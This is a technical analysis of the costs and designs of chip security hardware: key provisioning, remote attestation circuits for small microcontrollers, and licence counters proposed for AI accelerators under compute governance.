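The simplest option for a small manufacturer is to buy secure elements with the keys already inside. Microchip's *ATECC608B-TNGACT* lists such a chip, with credentials for a long-range radio network, at $1.02 each in multiples of 2,000, $1.26 in multiples of 100 and $1.58 in multiples of ten. Octopart's *Microchip ATECC608B-TFLXTLSU* lists another pre-provisioned version at a similar price, $1.06 each for 1,000 chips.

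The blank ATECC608C costs about 56 cents at comparable quantities, so loading the keys appears to add 45–50 cents. Some of that difference may come from comparing two generations of the chip, since the extra cost is only about 32 cents over the distributor's 70-cent price for the blank ATECC608B. Either way, the extra is far more than the factory steps cost, and it presumably includes the seller's margin and, for the radio chip, access to the network's key server.

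A manufacturer that makes its own certificates pays mainly for the issuing service. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges $400 a month to run a certificate authority, plus 75 cents each for the first 1,000 certificates in a month, 35 cents each for the next 9,000, and 0.1 cents each after that. A million certificates in one month would cost $5,290, or about half a cent each. Ten thousand in one month would cost 43 cents each, about what a small buyer pays extra for a pre-provisioned secure element.

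Manufacturers can use this service for Matter, but AWS cautions that the standard's certificate policy also covers people and processes. Feasycom, which makes radio modules, says in *Introduction to the Two Communication Models of Matter and Related Certification Costs* that an outside company will program each device's identity for a few cents. A manufacturer can instead build its own system for about $100,000, with yearly audits. If "a few cents" means three, the manufacturer would need to make about 3.3 million devices to recover the $100,000, before paying for audits. Some members of the Connectivity Standards Alliance, which runs Matter, would also pay a separate $3,000 fee for product certification, or 0.3 cents per device over a million devices.

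HDCP has a longer record of per-device fees. It encrypts video sent from a player or computer to a screen, so that people can't copy it from the cable. Intel developed it, and a company called Digital Content Protection issues the secret keys. Under the company's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024), a manufacturer pays $15,000 a year plus $15,000 for a million sets of keys, $7,500 for 100,000 or $3,000 for 10,000. It pays nothing further for each unit sold.

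Other schemes for protecting video have had similar fees. Philips' *OCPS term sheet*, an old proposal for broadcast television, offered 100,000 certificates and keys for $3,000, which Philips described as "at cost". A licence excerpted in Law Insider's *Unique Device Certificates Sample Clauses* sets a fee of 5–7 cents for each device's certificate.

The cost per device depends heavily on volume. These figures assume that the manufacturer buys everything in one year and, for AWS, in one month:

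| Cost per device | 10,000 devices | 100,000 devices | 1 million devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS certificate | 43 cents | 4.4 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Philips proposal | 30 cents | 3 cents | 3 cents |
| HDCP keys, without the yearly fee | 30 cents | 7.5 cents | 1.5 cents |
| HDCP keys, with the yearly fee | $1.80 | 22.5 cents | 3 cents |
| Own Matter system, before audits | $10 | $1 | 10 cents |

These are prices, and generating a key probably costs much less. HDCP's key fees tripled in March 2024 from the $5,000 per million listed in Law Insider's *Common use of Device Key Fees Clause in Contracts*, although the cost of computing a random number surely hadn't tripled. Manufacturers of HDCP devices can't buy the keys from another supplier, and a licensing authority with the same monopoly could also raise its fees.

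Key handling also adds administrative work and waiting time. According to Digital Content Protection's *FAQs*, an HDCP manufacturer must appoint one person to receive the keys, send a public key by email, and confirm its fingerprint by fax. Orders normally take at least 30 days. Seven-day service costs an extra $5,000 for up to a million sets, or half a cent per set for a full million.

A leak would be much more expensive, because a serious breach of the confidentiality rules costs the manufacturer $1 million. Digital Content Protection can also revoke a device's keys if they become public or turn up in more than one device. New video then comes with a list of revoked keys, and players may block the video from the affected screens.

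The agreement offers manufacturers little protection if a revocation is a mistake. In some cases the company may pay up to $25 per device, but its total liability can't exceed the manufacturer's yearly fee. If that fee is $15,000, a manufacturer with a thousand wrongly blocked televisions would receive at most $15 for each. A licensing scheme that could switch off processors would need to settle who pays for such mistakes, which might matter more to manufacturers than the price of a key.

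Certificates that expire cost more, because the issuer has to keep replacing them. At AWS's prices, weekly certificates for a million devices would cost about 10 cents per device each year. Daily certificates, like Azure Sphere's, would cost about 42 cents. A large issuer could run its own servers for much less, but would have to keep them running for as long as the devices were in use.

### When handling costs more than silicon

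Three cents is a fair estimate of the cost of giving a device its key and certificate at a volume of a million devices. It matches Philips' price and the cost of HDCP keys including the yearly fee, and fits Feasycom's "few cents". The same amount would buy silicon for about 140,000 gates at 90 nm, 630,000 at 28 nm or 4.4 million at 7 nm.

Handling therefore costs more than silicon for small security blocks. The silicon for a 10,000-gate block at 90 nm costs 0.21 cents, about a fourteenth of the handling cost. Silicon costs more than handling for large blocks at old nodes, such as Earl Grey, which would need 70 cents of silicon at 90 nm. At 7 nm, the two costs are fairly close even for large designs. The silicon would cost about 4 cents for a block like the MT3620's Pluton and about 6 cents for Caliptra 1.0.

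A licensing scheme could avoid most of the key handling, because the authority's public key is the same in every chip and the manufacturer can build it into the read-only memory. Each licence works on only one chip, because it must match a random number (a nonce) that the chip generated. Each chip would need a random-number circuit but no secret key or certificate of its own.

The drawback is that the authority couldn't tell which chip had asked for a licence, or whether the request came from a chip at all. It could charge for each licence or check the buyer's identity, but it couldn't count the chips in use or cap the number of licences per chip. Doing either would require a unique key in each chip, which would add the cost of handling those keys.

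## Attestation circuits designed for very small microcontrollers

Researchers have built attestation circuits for processors far smaller than the security blocks described so far. The best-known design, VRASED, adds between 1% and 7% to the logic of a 16-bit core, depending on the measurement. The addition is small because ordinary software does the cryptography and the added hardware only guards that software. But checking 4 KB of memory takes almost half a second at 8 MHz, during which the microcontroller can do nothing else.

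The designs are meant for chips such as Texas Instruments' MSP430 and Microchip's AVR ATmega, which have 8- or 16-bit cores, typically run at 1–16 MHz and can address about 64 KB of memory. These chips usually run a program directly, with no operating system and no hardware to isolate pieces of software from each other. Most of the prototypes extend openMSP430, an open-source version of the MSP430, so their costs can be roughly compared.

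### Guarding a routine in read-only memory

De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, introduced VRASED. A server sends the device a nonce, and the device runs a routine stored in ROM that computes

response = HMAC(KDF(K, nonce), memory contents)

K is a secret key that the chip shares with the server. KDF derives a one-time key from K, and HMAC is a keyed hash, which only someone with the key can compute. The server has a copy of the expected memory contents, so it repeats the calculation on that copy and compares the results.

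Malware that got hold of K could give the right answer for a program that was no longer there. VRASED therefore adds a hardware monitor, which watches seven signals from the core, including the address of the current instruction and the address of each memory access. It resets the chip immediately if

- any instruction outside the routine reads the key or touches the routine's private working memory;
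- the processor enters the routine anywhere except at its first instruction, or leaves it anywhere except at its last;
- an interrupt arrives while the routine is running; or
- the DMA controller, which copies data without the processor's help, touches the key or the private memory, or is active at all while the routine runs.

In logic, the rule for the key is

reset = (read) AND (address is in the key's region) AND NOT (current instruction is in the routine)

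The monitor is small because this takes only a few address comparisons. The entry and exit rule stops an attacker from jumping into the middle of the routine and using a fragment of it to leak the key. The ban on interrupts stops malware from pausing the check and copying itself into memory that the routine has already hashed.

The team used model-checking software to confirm that the monitor follows the rules in every state it can reach. They also found a flaw in SMART, a 2012 design that pioneered this mix of hardware and software. There is a short delay between the software disabling interrupts and the interrupts stopping. SMART's design did not account for this delay, during which an attacker could have obtained the key.

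### How long a check takes

The VRASED team compared their design with SMART and with SANCUS, which does the hashing in hardware. These are the times for attesting 4 KB:

| | Million cycles | Seconds at 8 MHz | Seconds at 48 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANCUS | 1.3 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| VRASED | 3.6 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| SMART | 9.2 | 1.15 | 0.19 |

An MSP430 doesn't reach 48 MHz, but some small ARM microcontrollers do. Their 32-bit cores would probably also need fewer cycles, so the figures in the last column are conservative.

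The three designs also compute different functions. SANCUS uses a lightweight hash with a short output, which gives weaker security. SMART uses SHA-1, which is normally faster than VRASED's SHA-256, so SMART's slowness probably comes from its code rather than its hardware.

VRASED takes about 880 cycles to hash each byte, ten times as many as SHA-256 software takes on the main processor of the Bologna team's OpenTitan chip. At that rate, hashing a full 64 KB would take 7.2 seconds at 8 MHz.

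During a 0.45-second check, the device can't respond to a button, read a sensor on schedule or receive a message. A serial link at 115,200 bits per second would deliver about 5,000 bytes in that time, and the chip would lose nearly all of them. A motor controller that adjusts its output 1,000 times a second would miss 450 adjustments. The program also has to switch interrupts off before it calls the routine, or the next interrupt will reset the chip.

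One way around this is to hash the memory in blocks, in a secret random order, and allow interrupts between blocks. Malware can still move around, but it has to guess which block comes next. If it jumps to a random block before each of n measurements, it escapes a full pass with probability

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 37%

Five passes reduce this to less than 1%, but take five times as long. *SMARM+* (2026) analyses and extends this method for devices with strict timing requirements.

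*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) describes RATA, which is mainly designed to catch malware that infects a device and erases itself before the next check. RATA also shortens the check. Extra hardware detects every write to program memory. One version records the time of the write, but cheap chips rarely have a trustworthy clock, so a second version uses the server's nonces instead.

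After a change to the program, the hardware copies the nonce from the next genuine request into a 32-byte store that software can read but not write. The stored nonce stays the same as long as the program does. The server records when it sent each nonce, so it can work out how long the program has been unchanged. The chip has to authenticate each request, because otherwise malware could send it an old nonce and hide the change.

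Once the server has checked the whole memory, the chip only needs to hash the 32-byte store in later checks. This takes about 50 milliseconds at 8 MHz, however long the program is, compared with about a second for a full check of 8 KB. If the program changes, the next check has to be a full one.

### From checking memory to controlling it

*A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) introduced a design, now known as APEX, that proves a program ran, not just that it is in memory. It adds a one-bit flag that software can't set. The hardware sets the flag when a chosen piece of code starts, and clears it if an interrupt stops the code or if anything later alters the code or its output. The HMAC covers the flag, the code and the output together. In a demonstration with a fire sensor, the proof let a fire department distinguish a real temperature reading from one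 faked by malware. Producing a proof over 8 KB takes about 0.9 seconds at 8 MHz, plus the time to run the code.

*CASU* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2022) goes further by preventing unauthorised changes. Its monitor resets the chip if anything except a ROM routine writes to the program, or if the processor tries to run code from outside the approved region. An update must carry a valid HMAC and a higher version number, and the ROM routine checks both before it switches to the new program. This takes about 200 milliseconds for a 734-byte program at the prototype's speed. The chip needs enough flash to hold the old and new versions at once.

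Whoever holds CASU's key decides what software the chip can run, which is close to what a licensing authority would want. But the key is shared, so anyone who can check a response can also forge one, and a device can't prove anything to a third party. If a regulator gave its keys to inspectors, the inspectors could fake both updates and attestations.

Public-key signatures would solve this, but the CASU paper says that neither making nor checking them is viable on an MSP430, which may be too pessimistic. The VRASED paper cites an elliptic-curve key exchange on the same chip that takes about 9 million cycles, or 1.1 seconds at 8 MHz. Checking a signature takes somewhat more work, so verifying a monthly licence might take only a few seconds, provided that the code fitted in the chip's memory.

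Malware can also ignore a request for attestation. *GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) describes hardware that guarantees a response. When a timer expires, an input changes or a network message arrives, the hardware forces a chosen routine to run, even if malware controls everything else. Tampering with the routine or the interrupt settings that trigger it resets the chip, and the routine runs first after every reset. In one demonstration, a network command restarts a chip that malware has taken over.

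All these designs are small by the standards of Caliptra or OpenTitan. Each percentage below is relative to the bare openMSP430 core in the same paper:

| Design | What it provides | Extra look-up tables | Extra registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRASED | Attestation on request | 122 (6.6%) | 37 (5.4%) |
| RATA with a clock | Time of the last change | 26 (1.4%) | 10 (1.4%) |
| RATA without a clock | Nonce marking the last change | 70 (3.8%) | 33 (4.8%) |
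| APEX | Proof that code ran | 302 (16%) | 44 (6%) |
| CASU | Control over updates | 99 (5.3%) | 34 (4.9%) |
| GAROTA | Guaranteed response | 42 (2.3%) | 33 (4.8%) |

The units come from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that engineers can rewire to test a design. A look-up table does the work of a small group of gates, and a register stores one bit.

Small differences in the table mean very little. RATA, APEX and CASU all include VRASED, yet RATA appears smaller than VRASED alone. The later papers report 13 to 60 look-up tables for VRASED instead of 122. The unmodified core also varies, from 1,813 to 1,904 look-up tables, a range as large as some of the additions. Changes in the core and in the synthesis software probably explain most of this variation.

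*Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2024) gives a more consistent comparison. VRASED adds about 2% more look-up tables and 4.5% more registers, while APEX adds 16% and 6%. VRASED, RATA and APEX together add 18% and 7%, so adding RATA to a chip that already has APEX takes very few extra look-up tables and registers.

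According to the VRASED team, SANCUS adds 12 times as many look-up tables as VRASED and 22 times as many registers. VRASED adds 122 look-up tables, so SANCUS would add nearly 1,500, about four-fifths as many as the whole core uses.

### Newer designs that follow a running program

An attacker can sometimes misuse a genuine program without changing its code, by making its instructions run in the wrong order. Several recent designs try to detect this. CARAMEL, described in *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026), logs every jump the program makes and sends the log to a server. The program can fill one half of the log while the chip sends the other. With a 2 KB log and a network delay of 100 milliseconds, four test programs took 25–41% longer than with logging that didn't guarantee delivery. They took 49–71% longer with an earlier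 design, because the chip had to stop and wait for the server each time the log filled up.

Lengert and colleagues report that attestation adds 541 look-up tables and 283 registers, increases of 4.5% and 17% over a microcontroller with its peripherals. Relative to the bare core, the baseline in the other papers, these increases would be about 29% and 41%.

*EILID* (2025) reuses CASU's hardware and does the checking in software, adding about 25 microseconds to each function call. A program that made a thousand calls a second would spend 2.5% of its time on this checking. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) combines GAROTA with either CASU or RATA to attest whole networks of devices.

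Power figures are rare in this field. *Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) gives one for a circuit that shuts down a compromised task and lets the others continue. The synthesis software estimated that this circuit raised standing power from 71 to 76 milliwatts. At the 90 nm leakage rate used for the 10,000-gate block, an extra 5 milliwatts would correspond to 2.5 million gates, but this circuit is smaller than most of those in the table. Nearly all of the power must therefore come from the FPGA itself, so the figure does not show how much power the circuit would use in a manufactured chip.

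### What the percentages leave out

Look-up table counts are hard to convert into gate counts, because one table can replace anything from a single gate to several dozen. If each table counts as five gates and each register as six, the openMSP430 core has about 13,000 gates. This is plausible, since the minimal 32-bit core described by Harris and colleagues has 14,000. By the same rule, VRASED's monitor has about 800 gates, which would cost 0.02 cents at 90 nm.

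The true cost may be higher. *AuthenTree* (2025), which describes an authentication circuit for processors assembled from several dies, gives the size of one design both as 1,740 look-up tables and 1,054 registers and as 0.0071 mm² at 14 nm. Under the rule, the look-up tables and registers convert to 15,000 gates, which should fit in a fifth to a half of that area. If the estimate for VRASED's monitor is too low by the same factor, the monitor might cost as much as 0.1 cents.

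VRASED's memory costs more than its monitor. It needs 4.5 KB of ROM, nearly all of it for the HMAC code, and reserves 2.3 KB of RAM. At the 90 nm price of 0.07 cents per kilobyte, the RAM would cost 0.16 cents. The ROM would add at most 0.3 cents, and probably much less because ROM is denser than RAM. One variant of VRASED avoids reserving RAM by erasing its working memory after each check, but the chip must then wipe its RAM every time it starts.

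SANCUS has no HMAC routine, so it needs neither this ROM nor the working memory. Its extra logic takes roughly 10,000–12,000 gates, or 0.2–0.3 cents by the same rule, about the same as VRASED with its memory. If the true gate count is five times what the rule gives, SANCUS would cost two to four times as much as VRASED. In either case the cost gap is much smaller than the twelvefold difference in look-up tables, and SANCUS attests almost three times as fast, so a designer who compared only look-up tables could reject it too quickly.

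The prototypes also lack the key storage a product would need. VRASED keeps its key in ROM, but ordinary ROM is identical in every copy of a chip, so giving each chip its own key would require fuses or locked flash. Fuses for a 256-bit key would cost about 0.05 cents, possibly more than the monitor. However, a microcontroller's flash, RAM and connection pads often take up more area than its core, so a monitor that adds 5% to the core's area adds a smaller percentage to the whole chip's.

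VRASED, CASU and the designs built on them exclude physical attacks, which is their most serious omission. CASU's threat model excludes even someone reprogramming the chip through a cable. This is reasonable against remote hackers, but in a licensing scheme the attacker may be the owner. The chip would need at least a locked debugging port, and probably protection against power analysis, which can take far more circuitry than the processor itself. Earl Grey's masked AES engine alone takes 113,000 gates, more than eight times the estimate for the openMSP430 core.

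### DICE and TrustZone for microcontrollers

Chipmakers have two other ways to protect keys on small devices. One is DICE, which Caliptra uses to give each program a secret tied to its hash. *Mjolnir* (2026), a paper on finding flaws in root-of-trust firmware, explains that this chain of secrets starts from one unique to the chip.

A microcontroller can support attestation with very simple hardware. It needs storage for the device secret, ROM for the start-up code, and a latch that blocks access to the secret until the next reset. The start-up code finishes with the secret before any other program runs, so the chip doesn't need a monitor to watch every instruction. The latch takes only a few gates, and most of the added silicon goes into key storage and the ROM for the hashing code.

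The hashing also happens at start-up, when it disrupts the device least. With code as slow as VRASED's, hashing an 8 KB program at 8 MHz would add about 0.9 seconds to start-up. After that, the device could answer each nonce with a short HMAC, which should take about as long as RATA's 50-millisecond check.

But the program has to hold its derived secret to answer attestation requests. Malware that took over later could copy that secret and keep answering as the approved program, even after a restart, until an update changed the program's hash. VRASED's key never leaves its ROM routine, so malware can't copy it this way.

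The second method is Arm's TrustZone for microcontrollers, available in cores such as the Cortex-M23 and Cortex-M33. Like TrustZone on phones, it divides software into a normal and a secure world. The core compares each memory address with up to eight regions to determine which world it belongs to. Each region needs a 27-bit start address and a 27-bit end address, so all eight need 432 stored bits. At six gates per bit, that is about 2,600 gates, not counting the comparison circuits and each world's own registers. By the same rough rule, TrustZone's isolation circuits are therefore several times the size of VRASED's monitor.

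Aliaj and colleagues state that TrustZone costs more than an entire MSP430-class microcontroller. That is plausible for a complete 32-bit processor with TrustZone, but probably not for the isolation circuits alone.

TrustZone allows interrupts while secure code runs, which is an important advantage for devices with strict timing. A motor controller, for example, could keep working during a check, because the hardware saves and clears the secure registers before normal-world code runs. Malware could use these interrupts to move around in memory, so the secure code would have to block changes to the program until the check finished.

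TrustZone only separates the secure and non-secure worlds, so the manufacturer still has to add a device key, secure start-up code and attestation software. In a product that already uses a core with TrustZone, these additions may need little or no extra silicon. To use TrustZone, a maker of 16-bit chips would have to switch to a new core and adapt all its customers' programs, so a monitor like VRASED's would probably be much cheaper.

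## Counters that stop a chip when its licence runs out

A licensing counter would stop a chip when its licence runs out. By contrast, a device that fails attestation usually keeps running, although a server can refuse to deal with it. The counter needs only about 500 gates, but checking the signature on each licence takes far more. A complete block would need about 20,000 gates, roughly twice the number in the best-known proposal, and the silicon would cost only 0.4 cents at 90 nm. On ordinary computers, a bigger difficulty than cost is that people switch the computers off.

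### Petrie's security block

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across an AI accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential circuit, such as an adder or a switch that routes data left or right. It works like a dead man's switch, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. The steps are:

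1. The power comes on with the allowance at zero, so the essential circuit doesn't work.
2. The block generates a 128-bit nonce from a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose timing varies unpredictably.
3. The chip's owner sends the nonce to the licensing authority and receives a signed licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its read-only memory. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to the allowance.
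5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the essential circuit stops until another licence arrives.

Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, a new nonce would have a chance of about 10⁻²⁵ of matching an old one.

The large number of blocks defends against tampering. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Its engineers might bypass one block by cutting and rejoining wires under a microscope, but they would have to repeat this thousands of times on every chip without damaging the circuits next to the blocks.

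All of this exists only on paper. Ansari rates on-chip metering as needing further research, and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes.

### Rebuilding the estimate

Petrie estimates the size of a block from its largest part, the circuit that checks signatures:

9,000 gates × 4 transistors per gate = 36,000 transistors, rounded up to 40,000

40,000 transistors × 10,000 blocks ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of the transistors in an Nvidia H100

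The 9,000 gates come from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, a design by Erich Wenger and Michael Hutter of Graz University of Technology. Their processor multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a large number, which is the slowest step in checking a signature. But a check needs two of these multiplications, plus hashing and some other arithmetic. Wenger and Hutter (2011), in *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations*, also give sizes for complete signature circuits. All the gate counts here include memory:

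| Circuit | Gates | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplication, 163-bit binary curve | 8,958 | 285,000 |
| Signing, 191-bit binary curve | 15,293 | 495,000 |
| Checking, 191-bit binary curve | 16,618 | 892,000 |
| Signing, 192-bit prime curve | 14,644 | 1,394,000 |
| Checking, 192-bit prime curve | 15,747 | 1,417,000 |

A complete check therefore takes at least 75% more gates than Petrie allows for. The keys these curves use are also too short for a new product. Key length matters a great deal here because every block contains the same public key, so anyone who broke it could issue licences for every chip.

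A 256-bit curve would need a third more working memory and a longer program, bringing the circuit to roughly 18,500 gates. The nonce, the random-number circuit and the counter would add perhaps 1,500 more, for a total of about 20,000. The work grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so one check would take about 3.4 million cycles, or 34 milliseconds at 100 MHz and 0.4 seconds at 8 MHz. If the licence arrives before the old allowance runs out, the check can run in the background without causing a delay.

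Petrie's percentage is a share of transistors, which can differ from a share of area because memory packs transistors tightly, while the circuits that drive a chip's connections take a lot of room for few transistors. Here the two shares agree. The 7 nm gate area used throughout, with room for wiring, works out at 98 million transistors per mm², and the H100 averages the same over its 814 mm². Ten thousand blocks of 20,000 gates would take 8.2 mm², or 1% of the chip. Nvidia makes the H100 on a denser process than 7 nm, so the true share is probably a little lower. Petrie's figure is too low by about half, but the conclusion that the blocks would be a small part of an accelerator is still correct.

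The blocks also seem to need little power and bandwidth. At the 28 nm leakage rate, 10,000 blocks would draw about 0.2 watts, while an H100 can draw 700. Petrie's estimate of about 10 KB for the nonce traffic is too low for this many blocks, because 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 KB. The signatures sent back would add another 640 KB. Most data centres could easily handle this traffic, but the operators of an isolated one might worry that the outgoing data could be used to leak information secretly.

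### Does the block displace useful circuits?

Chipmakers might object that security blocks take up room they could use for computing. Petrie replies that the area is minimal, but concedes that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the physical layout. The reply is sound as far as silicon is concerned, since the 8.2 mm² would cost about $1.40 at the 7 nm price.

Silicon cost understates the loss on a very large chip. The H100 is close to the largest chip a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so Nvidia can't easily make it bigger to fit the blocks. If 1% less room for computing meant 1% less performance, the buyer of a $30,000 accelerator would lose $300 of value, about 200 times the cost of the silicon. The real loss is probably smaller, because Nvidia already disables 12 of the chip's 144 processor clusters to allow for manufacturing defects.

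An ordinary processor could use just one block, which would make the objection very weak. At 7 nm, the block would take up less than a hundred-thousandth of a 100 mm² phone chip and cost about a hundredth of a cent. A hundred blocks would cost 1.4 cents at 7 nm but 42 cents at 90 nm, so makers of cheap 90 nm chips couldn't afford Petrie's defence, which relies on having many blocks.

With a single block, an attacker has only one circuit to defeat. Petrie suggests adding detectors that reset the allowance when someone disturbs the voltage, and adding duplicate counters inside each block. Another counter would add only 500 gates, but duplicating the signature check as well would double the size of the block.

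### Blocks that use secrets instead

Petrie also suggests including some blocks that check licences with AES encryption, as a precaution against quantum computers. Each would share a 256-bit secret key with the authority. Petrie states that an AES core with protection against power analysis occupies 20 µm² at 40 nm, and that tens of thousands of them would fit in less than 1% of a modern accelerator.

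Petrie's figure of 20 µm² for an AES core can't be right. A single gate takes about 0.78 µm² at 40 nm, so that area would hold about 26 gates. Most AES engines have to store at least 256 bits of data and key, at about six gates per bit. In 2011, Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues described what they believed to be the smallest AES engine yet, with 2,400 gates and a 128-bit key. It would occupy about 1,900 µm² at 40 nm. Lan, of Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research, describes a manufactured 40 nm engine that takes 1,800 µm², 90 times Petrie's figure. Protecting an engine against attack makes it larger still, and Earl Grey's protected engine has 113,000 gates.

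Petrie cites *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). Its abstract reports that the protected engine is at least 55% smaller than the best earlier one, but gives no area in µm². The 20 µm² might be a mistake for 20,000 µm². This is a guess, but 20,000 µm² would hold about 26,000 gates, which is plausible for a protected engine.

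If it is right, 10,000 AES blocks would take up about 1.3% of a chip the size of the H100 at 7 nm, and Petrie's "tens of thousands" would take up several per cent. Unprotected engines would be ten times smaller, but an attacker could extract their keys. Petrie would limit the damage by giving every block a different key, so the factory would have to load 10,000 keys into each accelerator.

Another variant uses no cryptography. The factory writes 10,000 random bits into a block's antifuses and gives the authority a copy. Each month the block picks 50 positions at random, and a valid licence must contain the bits at those positions. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. Petrie estimates that this would take 2²⁵ guesses, or about a year at one guess a second.

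This is too optimistic if an attacker can get a new set of positions after each failure, for instance by switching the power off and on. Some sets will contain unusually many known bits. On average, a guess at each position is right with probability ¾, so an attempt succeeds with probability

(¾)⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.8 million

At one attempt a second, that takes about 20 days. Asking for 60 bits out of 12,000 would bring the time back up to a year. If each fuse and its transistor take up 40 µm², as assumed earlier, 12,000 fuses with their transistors would cost about 2.4 cents at 90 nm, nearly six times as much as the public-key block.

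### Why checking a licence can cost less than attesting

The saving comes from storing only a public key, which leaves no secret to shield or load. This avoids 3 cents of key handling, which is several times the price of the licensing block at 90 nm. Simpler arithmetic is not the reason, since in Wenger and Hutter's designs the circuit that checks a signature is 8–9% larger than the one that makes it.

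The random numbers can also be less perfect, because a licence nonce only has to be different every time. Signatures need unpredictable numbers, and partly predictable ones exposed the signing keys of Intel's older firmware TPMs. An attacker who forced the ring oscillator to repeat its output could reuse a licence, and Petrie would guard against that by combining several sources of randomness.

A public key in read-only memory cannot change after manufacture. If someone stole the authority's private key, every chip with the matching public key would accept forged licences for the rest of its life. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches, but each change would require at least one new mask, a non-recurring cost that a fuse-based key would avoid.

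Many processors could check licences with circuits they already have. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares licensing to Secure Boot on PCs. A chip that already checks its firmware's signature in protected hardware or read-only code could check a licence the same way. It would need to add only the nonce, the random-number circuit, the counter and the logic that blocks operation. Together, these additions would take about 1,500 gates and cost about 0.03 cents at 90 nm.

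### When the power goes off

Petrie's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. That suits a data centre, where accelerators can run for months, but a laptop whose owner shuts it down every night would need a new licence every morning, even if the last one had weeks left.

The laptop would also have to get online to request a licence. In an accelerator, a small controller can pass on the nonces and licences while the main circuits stay blocked, but a laptop normally needs its main processor to connect to Wi-Fi, and the block has just stopped that processor. The maker could let the laptop run without a licence for a few minutes after each start, but the owner could then keep restarting it. A slow mode that always works without a licence would be safer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a general scheme that allows this, in which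 a chip without a valid licence can lose only some of its capabilities.

The authority wouldn't need much computing power. If a million laptops started up between eight and nine in the morning, it would have to sign about 280 licences a second, which one ordinary server can do. An hour-long outage at the authority would be a much more serious problem. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to repair a broken connection, but a computer that has been off overnight has no licence time left to cover the repair.

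A small battery would solve most of this, because only the counter has to stay on. At 90 nm, the counter's 500 gates would leak about 1 µW, and a coin cell holds enough energy to supply that for decades. Desktop PCs already have a coin cell for the clock. The owner would gain nothing by removing the battery, because that would set the allowance to zero.

Chips could also run on prepaid licences. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version for existing security hardware. Each licence names one chip, grants it a number of clock cycles and has its own ID number. At start-up, or when the allowance runs out, the chip checks its non-volatile memory for a licence with a higher ID than any it has used. It records the new ID before adding the cycles, so the same licence can't work twice. This is called offline licensing because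 the chip needs no connection when it uses a licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a plan for a worldwide "pause button" on large AI training runs.

A month of daily licences, at 100 bytes each, would take up 3 KB of a laptop's flash. But the authority couldn't take them back, so a thief could start the laptop as many as 30 more times, and a government that wanted to stop all computers at once would have to wait for the licences to run out.

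The antifuse version of the security block needs no random numbers. Its nonce consists of the block's ID and a count of the licences it has used, which it records permanently by burning one antifuse for each licence. Five years of daily licences come to 1,826, so Petrie allows 2,000 bits. At 40 µm² each, they would occupy 0.08 mm² and cost 0.4 cents at 90 nm, about as much as the signature check. Antifuses are often smaller than fuses, so this is probably an upper limit.

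Burning an antifuse requires a high voltage, usually from a circuit outside the block. An attacker who disabled that circuit could stop the count and use one licence repeatedly. The block should therefore confirm that the antifuse has changed before it grants the allowance.

The antifuses also limit how often a device can start, because each loss of power uses a licence. A device that restarted four times a day would use up all 2,000 in 500 days. It could then accept no more licences and would stop working for good.

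### What an ordinary processor would count

AI proposals often have chips count floating-point operations, because the total indicates how much training a chip could have done. A regulator would learn very little from that total on a PC. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act sets its threshold for powerful models at 10²⁵ operations. A processor that performed a trillion operations a second would take more than 300,000 years to reach it. Many microcontrollers have no floating-point circuits at all.

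Clock cycles are a better unit for a general-purpose chip. A cycle counter works on any processor, and the chip's owner can't slow the counter without slowing the processor too. This avoids the problem with Microsoft's firmware TPM, whose clock a compromised operating system could stop. At 3 GHz, a chip runs 2.6 × 10¹⁴ cycles a day, which just fits in a 48-bit counter.

A cycle count measures how long the processor ran, not what it did. A day of video calls uses up as much of the allowance as a day of code-breaking, so the counter would in effect enforce a lease. Counting completed instructions would use up less of the allowance when the computer is idle, but it wouldn't identify the work either. Ansari reports that a RAND study suggests looking at the share of multiply-and-add operations, which is high in AI programs. Graphics and audio software also use many of these operations, so a limit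 on their share would probably restrict some harmless programs.

A counter on the main cores would also miss work done elsewhere on the chip. Phone and PC chips usually have a graphics processor and often an AI accelerator. A licensing scheme would need to stop those too, either with extra counters or by blocking something they all use, such as the connection to memory.

### Existing counters and a separate guard

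Most large processors already have counters that measure their activity. According to Ansari, the H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, data traffic and power. RAND has suggested adding logic that would compare their readings with a maximum set by a licence. PC processors have similar counters, which programmers use to find why software is slow.

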